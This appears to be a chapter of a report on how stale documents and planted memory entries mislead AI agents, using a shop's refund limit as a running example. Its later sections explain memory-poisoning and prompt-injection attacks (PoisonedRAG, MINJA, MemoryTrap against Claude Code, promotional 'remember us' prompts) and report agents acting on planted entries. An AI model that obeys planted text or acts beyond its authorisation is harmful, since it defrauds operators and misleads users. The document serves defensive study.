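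How an agent should treat a line in an instruction file depends on whether the line is a rule or a description. Xu and Wu contrast "Run the tests before you commit" with "We use print for progress messages". The first is a rule, which remains valid even when a developer breaks it by skipping the tests, so an agent should obey it whatever the code looks like. The second is a description, which an agent should believe only if a search of the modules confirms it.

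The wording often doesn't show which kind a line is. "Use print() for progress messages" could record a habit the team has since dropped, or a decision it still expects everyone to follow. The MUI line is worded as a rule but also describes a goal, and a goal isn't wrong just because existing code falls short of it. Ghimire and Damian suggest that teams state the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change. A team still moving to logging might write, "New code must use logging; older modules still use print() and we are converting them." An agent that found print() in an old module would then know not to copy it.

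Even a clear statement can be hard to check. Ghimire and Damian found 357 sentences that stated dependency rules but could turn only 176 into checks a program could run, partly because some named parts of the system that did not correspond to any folder. Xu and Wu propose that developers train models to check descriptions against the code, which would make an added sentence unnecessary, but they did not test such a model. In the meantime, they suggest that teams use the conflicts agents report to correct their files. Both agents named a conflict in all 160 runs with the sentence, though the researchers scored only whether a reply named one, not whether it listed them all.

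A description also needs to be checked against something independent of it. Suppose someone checks the shop's $500 refund limit against recent refunds and finds many for $300 that no manager approved. Those refunds fit the limit, but the assistant may have paid them because it was following the stale line. The refunds team's current policy document would be a better test. Code has the same problem once agents have written part of it from an outdated file.

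## Outdated documents in retrieval indexes

The assistant can reliably check a stored refund limit against the refunds team's policy document only if it reads the current version. In many business systems, the assistant searches a retrieval index instead of opening the document, and the passages copied into the index can become outdated when the original changes.

### How an index drifts from its source

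According to Microsoft's documentation for Azure AI Search, a service for building search indexes, a finished index exists independently of the files it came from. Changes to those files reach the index only when an indexer, the program that copies documents into it, runs again. The delay can be short, as Microsoft's *Index data from Azure SQL Database* gives a minimum of five minutes between runs on a database table. It can also last indefinitely if someone has to start each update. In *Modify a data source for your Amazon Bedrock knowledge base*, AWS tells customers to start a sync every time they add, change or remove a file. If a refunds team lowers its limit from $500 to $100 and nobody runs the sync, the assistant will keep finding the $500 limit.

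Deletions are easier to miss than edits. According to Microsoft's *Change and delete detection using indexers for Azure Storage*, the indexer detects changed files by their timestamps but does not track deleted ones. If the refunds team simply deletes the old policy file, its passages can remain in the index. To avoid this, the team has to mark the file as deleted, wait for the indexer to remove its passages, and then delete the file. The indexer also needs a deletion policy from its first run, because adding one later does not remove passages from files deleted earlier. In that case, Microsoft suggests building a new index.

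That procedure doesn't cover every case. Some indexes turn each line of a file into a separate entry, and Microsoft warns that deleting a line from such a file leaves its entry in place until someone sends a separate deletion request. Other systems build an index in two stages, splitting documents into passages and then indexing the passages. In *Document not deleted when Blob is removed using Indexers*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Greentree reported that a deleted file was gone from the first index but its passages remained in the second and final index.

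Copies can also survive because of a setting or a renamed folder. AWS has a "Retain" option that keeps embeddings after someone deletes the data source they came from. On one type of Azure storage, renaming a folder does not update the timestamps of the files inside, so the indexer skips them and the index keeps their old addresses. Restoring a deleted file can instead leave the index without a document that is in force again, because the file comes back with its old timestamp and the indexer may skip it.

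The documentation shows that these faults can happen, but not how often. Regular syncing would prevent many of them, but not when the source itself is out of date.

### An outdated wiki at Amazon

In March 2026, Amazon disclosed that an engineer had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". The mistake was involved in one of several recent incidents on the company's shopping site and app. Amazon said its own systems had allowed a user error to have a broader impact than it should have.

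The company was responding to a wider account in the Financial Times, which Roytburg (2026) summarised for Fortune in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. The newspaper reported four high-severity incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices. It had also seen two versions of an internal document for a meeting about the outages. The earlier version named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter, but someone removed that reference before the meeting. CNBC separately obtained a note in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, acknowledged that safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established.

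Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. It also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI, and said the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims. The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the deleted reference covered several months of incidents and Amazon's reply covered about a week.

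In Amazon's account, the AI tool gave advice and the engineer acted on it. Fortune quoted an earlier wording that used "an agent" instead of "an AI tool", but the agent did not change anything in that version either. Amazon did not disclose what the advice was, how old the wiki page was, or whether the tool had found it through a retrieval index. The case therefore only partly illustrates how an outdated document can cause harm, but it shows that a person between the AI and the system does not always catch the error.

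### Why similarity search cannot see time

Suppose a returns policy used to give customers 30 days and now gives them 60, and both versions are in the index. If a customer asks, "How long do I have to return shoes?", both passages match the question almost equally well. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, 2026) gives a change from 30 to 60 days as an example of this problem but does not measure the similarity scores.

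Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested how well embedding models distinguish between numbers. They wrote 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in a number, such as a 20 percent stake and a 5 percent stake. They then checked how often a model placed the right answer closer to the question. Across 13 models and 18 number formats, the average was 54 percent, against 50 percent for guessing. With four-digit whole numbers, the average was no better than guessing. The researchers left dates out of the test, but a year is a four-digit number, so the result is discouraging for any system that relies on the year in a passage to guide the search.

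Even an embedding model that represented numbers perfectly would have no basis for ranking one returns passage above the other, because the customer hasn't mentioned 30 or 60 and neither passage indicates which version is in force.

Some questions specify a time. *TempRetriever* (2025) reports that standard embedding-based search has no explicit representation of time to help it distinguish, for example, a question about the current US president's key policies from one about the policies of 2022. *TEMPS* (Hassani, Romero and colleagues, 2026) attributes this weakness partly to the relatively few explicit dates in the text used to train the underlying models.

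Xu estimated how often searches return outdated documents, using an artificial collection of policies on 60 topics, each in four successive versions. When the search ranked passages by similarity alone, an outdated version came first for 35 percent of questions about the current policy. Basing 40 percent of the score on a measure of time reduced that to 6.7 percent. The share of correct passages rose less, from 50 to 60 percent, so many of the results that replaced outdated ones were also wrong. Some may have been the recent but false chat messages that Xu had added to the collection.

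The same change had a larger effect on questions about what a policy had been on a past date, raising accuracy from 1.7 to 71.7 percent. Old versions are worth keeping for such questions, since a customer who bought shoes under the 30-day policy may need to know its terms. Xu measured similarity by comparing words and short phrases rather than using learned embeddings, and generated the collection only once, so the exact figures may differ in a working system.

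### What models do with an outdated document

If the search returns an outdated version, the model might still recognise that it is out of date. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested this on 317 cases in which official guidance or rules had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. They verified each reversal against dated official sources. One legal example is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to overrule *Chevron*, which had required judges to defer to government agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. The outdated claims had all once been correct, and nobody had planted them, despite the word "poisoning" in the title.

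Ahmed and colleagues first asked each question without any document. They then added a short statement of the old guidance and asked again. Their main measure counts only the questions that the model had answered correctly the first time:

P = (right without the document, wrong with it) / (right without the document)

This separates the harm done by retrieval from errors the model would have made anyway. An unclear answer counts as wrong. Another model judged the answers and agreed with human reviewers on 92.5 percent of a sample of 200.

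The researchers varied the wording around the outdated medical guidance for two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The neutral version introduced the guidance only as retrieved documentation from a certain year. Other versions called it the "most current" documentation, told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's prior knowledge, or did both. The table shows the share of correct answers that became wrong, out of 53 for Llama and 51 for Qwen.

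| Wording around the outdated document | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Year only, no instruction | 30% | 37% |
| "Most current", no instruction | 34% | 61% |
| Year only, instruction to follow it | 66% | 75% |
| "Most current", instruction to follow it | 66% | 76% |

The instruction accounts for much of the harm. With the neutral introduction, adding the instruction made 19 more answers wrong for each model and corrected none. Some of these errors occurred because the models followed the prompt. The neutral rates are better evidence that models rely on an outdated document without being told to. In the other three fields, those rates were 15 to 17 percent for Llama and 29 to 44 percent for Qwen.

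Larger models were not consistently safer. With both the "most current" label and the instruction to follow the document, Llama-3.1-70B lost 91 percent of its correct medical answers but only 17 percent of its correct software answers. GPT-5.5, a much stronger commercial model, lost 74 of 83 correct medical answers, or 89 percent. Ahmed and colleagues do not state the exact prompt beside the GPT-5.5 result, but their general description of the test includes the instruction, so the 89 percent probably reflects it too and should not be compared with the 30 and 37 percent. GPT-5.5 also lost 12 of 46 correct answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, though these samples are small.

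When given current medical guidance, the six open models tested corrected 97 to 100 percent of the answers they had got wrong on their own, and none of their correct answers became wrong. But they also followed outdated guidance too readily.

Hu and Ramachandran's largest model rarely followed an outdated value, but it had the current value in its context. The models here had only the outdated document and what they had learned in training. If the search returned only the old policy, the shop's assistant would have no source for the correct refund limit, because no model learns a private company's limit in training.

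Recognising that a document may be old did not reliably stop a model from using it. In a separate test, the two small models labelled each piece of medical guidance as current, superseded or uncertain. Llama labelled all 87 outdated statements as superseded, but it also gave that label to 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen labelled 76 of the outdated statements as uncertain and only one as superseded. When told to follow the guidance, Llama gave a wrong or unclear answer to 35 of the 53 questions whose guidance it had labelled superseded. Qwen did so for 36 of the 49 questions whose guidance it had labelled uncertain. The labels and answers came from separate prompts, so the models may have answered without taking into account that the guidance could be outdated.

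### The same document on two dates

In those tests, the current and outdated documents gave different advice, so a model's response could depend on the advice as well as on its age. Ahmed and colleagues removed that difference using 50 reversals for which official sources clearly identified when the old guidance stopped applying. They showed each model the same old document twice, changing only the question's stated date, from one when the document still applied to one when it no longer did. A document explaining *Chevron*, for instance, would be correct in 2023 but wrong in 2025. The model chose between the old answer and the new one, and it should have switched when the date changed.

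The researchers also tried stating explicitly when the old guidance stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table. The results below are all from tests without an instruction to follow the document. Each score is the percentage of questions to which the model gave the old answer while it was valid, minus the percentage to which it gave that answer afterwards. A model that always switched correctly would score 100 points.

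| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

With dates alone, the two large models switched correctly on only 6 and 7 of the 50 questions. When the prompt stated the end date, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly on all 50 in both formats, while Llama-3.1-70B did so on 47 with the sentence and 50 with the table. The small models improved much less.

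Poor reasoning about time only partly explains the weak results with dates alone. A document's date shows how old it is, but a two-year-old rule may still be in force. To switch correctly, a model had to remember from training that the rule had changed, and when. Once the prompt supplied the end date, the model only had to compare two dates. Consistent with this, the researchers found that parts of the large models that helped apply the end date also contributed to ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers.

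This suggests that labelling a refund policy "valid until 31 August 2026" helps a large model much more than labelling it "written in 2024". Someone still has to learn that the refund limit has changed and record the end date, which is part of deciding when stored entries should expire.

### Ranking documents by date

A system can also try to keep the old document from reaching the model. A *re-ranker* takes the best matches from a search and reorders them using further information. Ahmed and colleagues tested one that took the top four matches and gave each document d the following score for a question q:

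s(d, q) = 0.5 cos(d, q) + 0.5 r(d) + 0.1 I(d)

Here r(d) is the document's year, scaled from 0 for the oldest in the index to 1 for the newest. I(d) is 1 if the text contains explicit wording about supersession (a later entry replacing an earlier one) and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the old refund policy is from the oldest year in the index and has a similarity of 0.82 to the question, while the new one is from the newest year and has a similarity of 0.80. These numbers are illustrative. Neither policy includes wording about one replacing the other. Ranking by similarity alone puts the old policy first. The re-ranker gives the old policy 0.41 and the new one 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.90, which puts the new one first. If someone has recorded the two years the wrong way round, the old policy scores 0.91 and the new one 0.40, so the old policy leads by 0.51 instead of the 0.02 it led by on similarity alone.

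The researchers built an index with one current and two outdated documents for each question and had two models answer the questions from the search results. When the documents' dates were correct, re-ranking reduced the rate of wrong answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, and three of the four reductions were statistically significant.

| Field and model | Correct dates: similarity alone | Correct dates: re-ranked | No dates: similarity alone | No dates: re-ranked |
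|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% | 54.0% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 61.0% | 75.0% | 71.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9% | 56.3% | 59.8% | 57.5% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% | 52.9% | 49.4% | 50.6% |

Even with correct dates, more than half of the answers were wrong after re-ranking. These rates appear to cover every legal and medical question, including those the models could not answer unaided, so they cannot be compared directly with the earlier percentages. Without dates, the gains were small and could have been due to chance, and one result was slightly worse. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never chose the current document in any of the four fields, which made it worse than ordinary similarity search.

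Routine maintenance can produce wrong dates. If the indexer has skipped a restored file, Microsoft recommends saving the file's metadata again, which updates the "last modified" timestamp without changing the text. If a re-ranker used that timestamp, a restored three-year-old policy would appear new. An attacker who can add documents to the index may also be able to give them recent dates.

The formula can also fail even when every date is correct. Text similarities usually lie between 0 and 1, in which case they can change the score by at most 0.5, the same amount as the full range of years. A barely relevant new document that reaches the top four can therefore outrank an old one that answers the question exactly and still applies.

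Researchers have tried to match the time in a question with the time in a passage instead of favouring the newest passage. Hassani and colleagues convert a phrase like "in 2020" into an interval of days from a to b, and represent it by a bell curve with mean (a + b + 1)/2 and variance (b − a + 1)²/12, so a year gives a wider curve than a day. They score the match as 1/(1 + D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how poorly one curve approximates another.

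Unlike cosine similarity, this score changes when the question and passage swap time periods. By the formula, a question about a day in mid-2020 scores about 0.16 against a passage about the whole year, while a question about the whole year scores almost zero against a passage about that day. TEMPS trains a small model to reproduce the ordering these scores give, then combines the model's output with ordinary similarity. On a test built from passages on similar topics but different times, it ranked the right passage first for 25.4 percent of questions, compared with 19.9 percent for the best earlier method.

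The best balance between time and topic also varied. Hassani and colleagues gave time a weight of 0.3 on one test, 0.6 on another and 0.8 on a third. *Re3* (2025) describes a re-ranker that learns to set the balance separately for each question. Neither approach would help much with the two returns policies if neither passage mentions when it applies. TEMPS learned only from text with time expressions, and Hassani and colleagues rely on ordinary similarity for passages that have none.

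### Tracking versions

Software manuals usually have version numbers, which are more reliable than guesses based on wording or age. *VersionRAG* (Huwiler, Stockinger and Fürst, 2025) describes a retrieval system that uses them. When documents are added, a language model extracts each one's title and version, and the system links versions of the same document in order. It labels every stored passage with its version. It also records what changed between consecutive versions, either from a published list of changes or by comparing the texts.

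A language model classifies each question by whether the user wants content from a document, a list of versions or an account of what changed. If the question concerns Node.js version 15.14.0, the system restricts the similarity search to passages from that version, so it can't retrieve a version 16 passage that matches slightly better.

Huwiler and colleagues tested VersionRAG on 100 questions about 34 documents from three software projects. With its best language model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, it answered 90 percent correctly. Ordinary similarity search scored 58 percent. GraphRAG, which links the people, things and concepts mentioned in documents but doesn't represent document versions, scored 64 percent.

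Only 60 of the 100 questions depended on versions, and nearly all of the advantage over ordinary search came from them. The published percentages can be converted into counts:

| Type of question | Ordinary search | VersionRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Content that does not depend on the version | 35 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Content from a particular version | 11 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Which versions exist | 7 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
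| What changed between versions | 5 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Ordinary search answered 38 percent of version-dependent questions correctly, and VersionRAG answered 90 percent. VersionRAG did worst on questions about changes that no published list mentioned, answering 6 of 10 correctly. Its advantage shrank with weaker models. With Llama 3 8B, VersionRAG scored 55 percent overall and ordinary search 47 percent, partly because the smaller model more often misjudged what kind of question the user was asking.

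VersionRAG instructs the model to base its answer on the retrieved passages. In the experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, telling the model to follow the document greatly increased the harm from outdated text, so the benefit of VersionRAG depends on finding the right version. An indexing mistake also remains until someone corrects it or rebuilds the index.

Company policies are a harder case than software manuals. VersionRAG looks for a version label in a document's first pages, and a wiki page on refunds may not have one. Huwiler and colleagues also note that the system can't connect calendar dates with versions, so it couldn't tell which returns policy applied to shoes bought last March. Customers don't name a version when they ask about refunds. They want the policy that applies to their purchase, which may not be the newest one in the index if the refunds team has already uploaded next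 month's rules.

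## Planted entries and how they last

Unlike outdated policies, which were once correct and written in good faith, planted entries are false and meant to cause harm. An outsider who wants the shop's assistant to pay $300 refunds without approval has to get a false line into storage, and that line then has to reach the model and change what the assistant does. In published tests, the success rate of such attacks ranged from almost zero to about three-quarters, depending on the model and how the assistant's memory works.

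### What outlasts the session

*Prompt injection* means putting text into material that a model will read, such as a web page, so that the model follows it against the wishes of the user or operator. For example, an outsider might write on a web forum that refunds up to $500 need no approval. If the shop's assistant reads the post and then refunds a customer $300 without approval in the same session, that is ordinary prompt injection. The forum text leaves the context when the session ends, so the attack can work again only if the assistant rereads the page.

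If the assistant also saves the claim, the outsider has poisoned its memory. The claim can then return when other customers ask for refunds, even after the forum has deleted the post. According to Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, prompt injection requires the harmful text to be in the context every time, while memory poisoning requires one successful write.

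*MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, expresses this in two equations. M_t is the content of the memory store after session t, τ_t is the record of everything that happened in that session, and x_t is the user's request:

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

U is how the memory system updates the store when a session ends. ρ is its search, and c_t is the set of memories the search gives the model before the next task. An attacker who alters one tool result changes τ_t for a single session. If U carries the altered text into M_t, the text can reach c in any later session, even if the attacker does nothing more. The effect can also build up, because work the model does under the influence of a planted entry becomes part of the next session's record, which the system may save too.

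### From a forum post to a refund

The outsider's claim first has to reach the assistant in a session where the assistant can save memories. At this stage, the assistant fails to separate outside text from the user's own wishes, as in the earlier example of a saved note that merged a stranger's claim with the manager's instruction.

The memory system then has to keep the claim. Many systems select and rewrite what they save, and *MemPoison* (2026) criticises earlier research for assuming that they store text directly. Rewriting might remove a planted claim, but the attack can still work if only the wording changes. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) counts a write as successful if the meaning the attacker needs is still available later. The failure occurs at the boundary between a temporary session and permanent storage.

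Next, the assistant has to retrieve the claim during a suitable task. Unless the assistant loads its whole memory by default, the claim has to rank among the best matches in a search. An attacker who can guess what customers will ask can word the claim to resemble those questions. If the claim is retrieved, the system has failed to keep text from one session out of later sessions unrelated to its source.

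Finally, the assistant has to act on the claim. By now, the claim looks like something the assistant learned during its work, so the assistant no longer distinguishes having information from having permission. In experiments by Zhan and colleagues, models that had lost track of a memory's source took unauthorised actions about as often as authorised ones.

An attack must get through every stage to work, so its overall success rate is the product of the rates at each stage, each measured only on the cases that passed the one before. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured the stages separately. They built 700 test cases by combining false memories with ordinary documents such as news articles, legal filings and code. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in up to 99.8 percent of cases and Kimi K2.6 in 95 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much more resistant, at least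 on the 200 cases meant to change an agent's actions, where it saved the false memory in only 15 of them.

Pulipaka and colleagues then started new conversations without the original document. When the memory system retrieved a false memory, agents took the action the attacker wanted in 60 to 89 percent of tests, depending on the model. With a separate program managing the memory, the whole attack succeeded in 41.0 to 73.9 percent of tests of ordinary conversation. For agents carrying out tasks, the figure was at most 66 percent, reached on tasks closely related to the planted memory, but a real attacker can't choose what the user asks for next.

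An attack called GhostWriter also planted false entries more often than those entries took effect. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) used it against personal agents that can read email and manage calendars in *When Agents Remember Too Much*. According to Digital Trends' *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI’s memory*, the attack got false entries into memory about 98 percent of the time, and those entries later took effect about 60 percent of the time.

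### Four ways into memory

Dash and colleagues distinguish four *write channels*, or ways an agent comes to save something. The channels differ in what starts the write and what determines the saved text.

| Write channel | What starts the write | What determines the saved text |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text that directs the agent to save something | The instruction itself |
| Standing policy | Material that seems to fit a general rule in the system prompt, such as saving important information | The model's judgement |
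| Compaction | The context fills up or the session ends, so the agent condenses it | The prompt for summarising, and the model |
| Experience turned into a procedure | The agent finishes a task that it considers worth repeating | The agent's judgement |

The last channel produces skills, like the skill file that went stale at Supabase. A planted step in a skill is particularly risky because the agent follows the skill's instructions.

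Dash and colleagues argue that attacks through these channels succeed because of nine weaknesses. Two are in the model, which can't reliably separate instructions from data or keep track of which source a claim came from. Two more are in the prompts. Rules about what to save are often vague, and compaction prompts typically don't require the model to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones.

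The other five are in the surrounding software. Text from all sources shares one context, and the software usually doesn't check what the model decides to save before storing it. Outsiders can influence when compaction happens, since a long document fills the context sooner. Agents that write their own skills save them without inspection. Some agents also revise a skill each time they use it, treating any step that ran without an error as validated. If a planted step in the shop's refund skill skipped the manager's approval, the agent would treat every payment that went through as evidence that the step was valid, making the same mistake as a person who trusts an old entry because it has survived.

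### Two agents with the same model

To see how much these weaknesses matter in practice, Dash and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,240 attacks and ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. Both used GPT-OSS-120B with their default prompts and memory settings. In each test, the agent did an ordinary task, such as handling email or reading a file, with material that contained planted text. A second model then checked the memory store for an entry with the intended meaning. If there was one, the agent received a related question in a new session, and the second model judged whether the agent's response reflected the planted entry.

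The attacks fell into six classes. The percentages in the "acted on" columns include only cases in which the agent had saved the entry.

| Class of attack | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: acted on | Hermes: saved | Hermes: acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct command to save something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| A command that takes effect when the user agrees to something | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
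| A claim repeated so that compaction keeps it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| A false fact that seems worth remembering | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| An invented record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| An extra step in a task that becomes a skill | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

Multiplying the two rates for each class and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5 percent for OpenClaw and 43 percent for Hermes. Both systems used the same model, so the difference must come from the software around it.

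Dash and colleagues point to two design differences between Hermes and OpenClaw. Hermes saves information more freely and condenses its memory once it reaches 2,200 characters. It also copies its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a planted entry is present whatever the user asks. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to. Dash and colleagues conclude that agents become easier to poison in proportion to how freely they write and retrieve memories. Two agents are too few to show that the relationship is proportional, but the results are consistent with its general direction.

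The fourth and fifth classes are hard to defend against because the planted text contains no command. A false refund limit in a policy document looks like any other policy, and prompt-injection detectors caught such entries much less often than they caught explicit commands. OpenClaw saved few of the false facts, which suggests a more cautious rule about what to save helps even when the text looks harmless.

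The benchmark simplified how some attacks arrive. For email, Slack and web browsing, Dash and colleagues gave the agent the planted text in a block labelled as untrusted external data. A real agent would have fetched the text with a tool, possibly without such a warning. They also tested only one model, and the very different results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in *Hidden in Memory* suggest that the choice of model matters a lot.

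### From poisoned indexes to poisoned memories

Research on planted text began with retrieval indexes. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) describes an attack on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a model answers from retrieved documents. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds texts to the database that the system searches. With five planted texts for each question, the attack succeeded 90 percent of the time in a database of millions of texts. The size of the database gave little protection because the model receives only the few highest-ranking passages.

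*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that the earlier attack works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones among the retrieved passages. If the shop's index holds several current documents on refunds, they may outnumber a single false page in the results. The paper proposes a more practical attack, which can also affect questions related to the one the attacker chose.

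*AgentPoison* extended the idea from indexes to agent memory. The attack plants false examples that the agent retrieves when a user's request contains a trigger. The attacker needs direct access to the memory or database, which an ordinary outsider wouldn't have.

MINJA, the attack in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025), removed that requirement. The attacker is an ordinary user of an agent whose memory is shared with other users. By asking a series of questions, the attacker leads the agent to write and save misleading records, which it may later use to answer someone else. The attack got its records into memory over 95 percent of the time and changed the agent's later behaviour over 70 percent of the time on most datasets.

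*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) calls the conditions in those tests idealized because the agent's memory held few genuine entries. Sunil and colleagues repeated the attack on an agent that answers a whole staff's questions about hospital records, trying to make it return another patient's data. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded 62 percent of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 52.94 percent against Llama-3.1-8B. When they gave the agent six genuine entries before the attack, two of them about the patient in question, the success rates fell to 6.67 percent and zero, respectively.

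Genuine entries seem to have helped in two ways. The agent retrieved at most three memories, those whose text was closest to the question, and genuine entries about the patient often took those places. The genuine entries also showed the model how to answer correctly. Llama almost always accepted the planted records, yet it never used the wrong patient's data when the memory also held genuine examples. Raising the number of misleading questions from two to four made no significant difference.

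The test used only one pair of patients, one question and two small models, but it suggests that a well-used memory is harder to poison on subjects it already covers. The protection would be weaker on a new subject, where a planted entry has no genuine entries to compete with. For example, an assistant with hundreds of memories about refunds may have none about a new supplier's bank details.

Later attacks are harder to notice. *MemoryGraft* (2025) plants records of supposed past successes, which change how an agent works without needing a trigger. *DriftGuard* (2026) lists several attacks that followed, including Trojan Hippo, whose entries stay dormant until a sensitive topic comes up, and MemMorph, which disguises entries as technical facts to influence which tools an agent chooses. Another, MemCollusion, uses entries that are harmful only when combined.

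That last approach is hard to catch by reviewing entries one at a time. Gao and colleagues (2026), in a separate paper also titled *MemPoison*, found that checks made when records are stored let through records that look benign but become harmful later, when combined with other records or when a trigger appears.

### Effects that appear later

A dormant entry also makes testing harder. Researchers at the University of Regina and the University of Calgary simulated 2,614 sequences of steps by agents with memory, and one of them described the results in an article republished by Stuff. They studied four types of attack, which they call chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. They tracked how the agent's behaviour changed over time, not just whether each attack succeeded.

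Some attacks were hard to distinguish from normal behaviour for much of the sequence. Slow drift and backdoor triggers in particular could pass tests that judged each step separately, because their effects appeared only in later interactions. If the shop's security team checked the assistant right after it read the outsider's forum post, the team might find nothing wrong, because the false limit would have no effect until a customer asked for a refund between $100 and $500.

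The risk didn't always rise steadily either. In some sequences, the agent's behaviour looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next, before the attack took effect. A second check that looks better than the first is therefore weak evidence that the danger has passed. The article gives no success rates, so it shows that a delayed attack can get past a single check, but not how often this happens.

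### A coding agent's memory files

Cisco researchers have also demonstrated memory poisoning on a widely used product, Claude Code, by attacking its memory files. In the Help Net Security interview, Habler calls this attack MemoryTrap.

The attack began when a user asked Claude Code to set up a code repository and approved the agent's offer to install the software packages the project needed. An installation script in the project then ran with the user's permissions. It overwrote the memory files of every project on the machine, along with a settings file that controls what the agent adds to its context before each prompt. The planted text then appeared in every project and session, even after the user restarted the computer.

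In the version Cisco tested, Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of its memory files into the system prompt, giving that text the highest authority it could have. Cisco first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a certain phrase, and the agent obeyed on every prompt. It then planted false security rules and asked the agent where to store an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to an online service. The agent recommended putting the key directly in a source file the team would share, advised against the usual safer methods and gave no warning.

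In MemoryTrap, the installation script edited the files directly instead of using any of the four write channels that Dash and colleagues describe. The model never decided whether to save anything, so a more cautious rule about what to remember would not have stopped the attack. Dash and colleagues deliberately excluded attackers who can edit the store, so their success rates don't measure this kind of attack.

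In version 2.1.50, Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt. This affects the last stage of the attack, because the text no longer has the same authority over the model. A script can still edit the files, and Claude Code was still loading its auto memory notes in April 2026. Lower authority may also help less than it seems to, since agents followed the stale STYLE.md file even though it was probably only tool output. Anthropic's position is that anything running as the user may change these files, and that users must vet the software they install.

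Cisco's account describes a demonstration and doesn't report any attacker using the method. Habler is also concerned that one planted memory could spread to other users and to subagents, the helper agents that handle part of a task for a main agent.

### Buttons that ask to be remembered

In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying a simpler method on the public. Their websites had "Summarize with AI" buttons designed to plant recommendations in assistants' memories. Clicking a button opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page, as the visitor expects, but also to remember the company as a trusted source.

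The company wrote the request, but it arrives as a message from the user, so the distinction between outside text and the user's wishes is lost before the model can apply it. Even a model that follows the instruction hierarchy perfectly would give the request the user's authority.

Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services, and one company sold security products. Microsoft found that all of them were real businesses, not hackers or scammers. Many probably had to build little themselves, since free tools exist for adding such buttons. The makers of these tools advertise the buttons as a way to appear more often in AI answers.

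The effects could go beyond favouring one company. Some of these websites have comment sections and forums, and Microsoft warns that once an assistant treats a site as trustworthy, it may treat whatever strangers post there the same way.

Microsoft doesn't report how many of the 50 prompts succeeded in putting anything into an assistant's memory. It says their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Microsoft has added protections to its own assistant, Copilot, and in several cases could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported.

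Microsoft nevertheless described the technique as "already widespread". But nine months later, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reported that David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, thinks attackers are not yet using memory poisoning broadly.

The two assessments are compatible, because Microsoft counted businesses promoting themselves and Kasabji was talking about attackers. Neither gives a good estimate of how common the practice is. Microsoft doesn't say how many links it reviewed, and 31 companies is a small basis for calling the practice widespread. Kasabji's view is expert opinion, and experts may be less likely to see attacks that succeed. The promotional prompts were easy to find because they contained words such as "remember" in a visible link, whereas a false refund limit in a shop's memory store would leave no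 such trace.

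## Choosing between an old entry and new evidence

When a new entry contradicts an old one, an AI system has to decide which to follow. It must let new evidence overrule stored entries to get rid of stale ones, but it must also distrust new evidence that contradicts them, because that evidence may have been planted.

Suppose the shop's assistant has a refund limit in memory and receives a different one, and then a customer asks for a $300 refund. In one case, the stored limit is $500 and the refunds team has just lowered it to $100. In the other, the stored limit of $100 is correct and an outsider has planted an entry that raises it to $500.

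| Policy | Genuine change, from $500 to $100 | Planted change, from $100 to $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Newest wins | Right: the assistant asks a manager | Wrong: it pays $300 without approval |
| Established wins | Wrong: it pays $300 without approval | Right: the assistant asks a manager |

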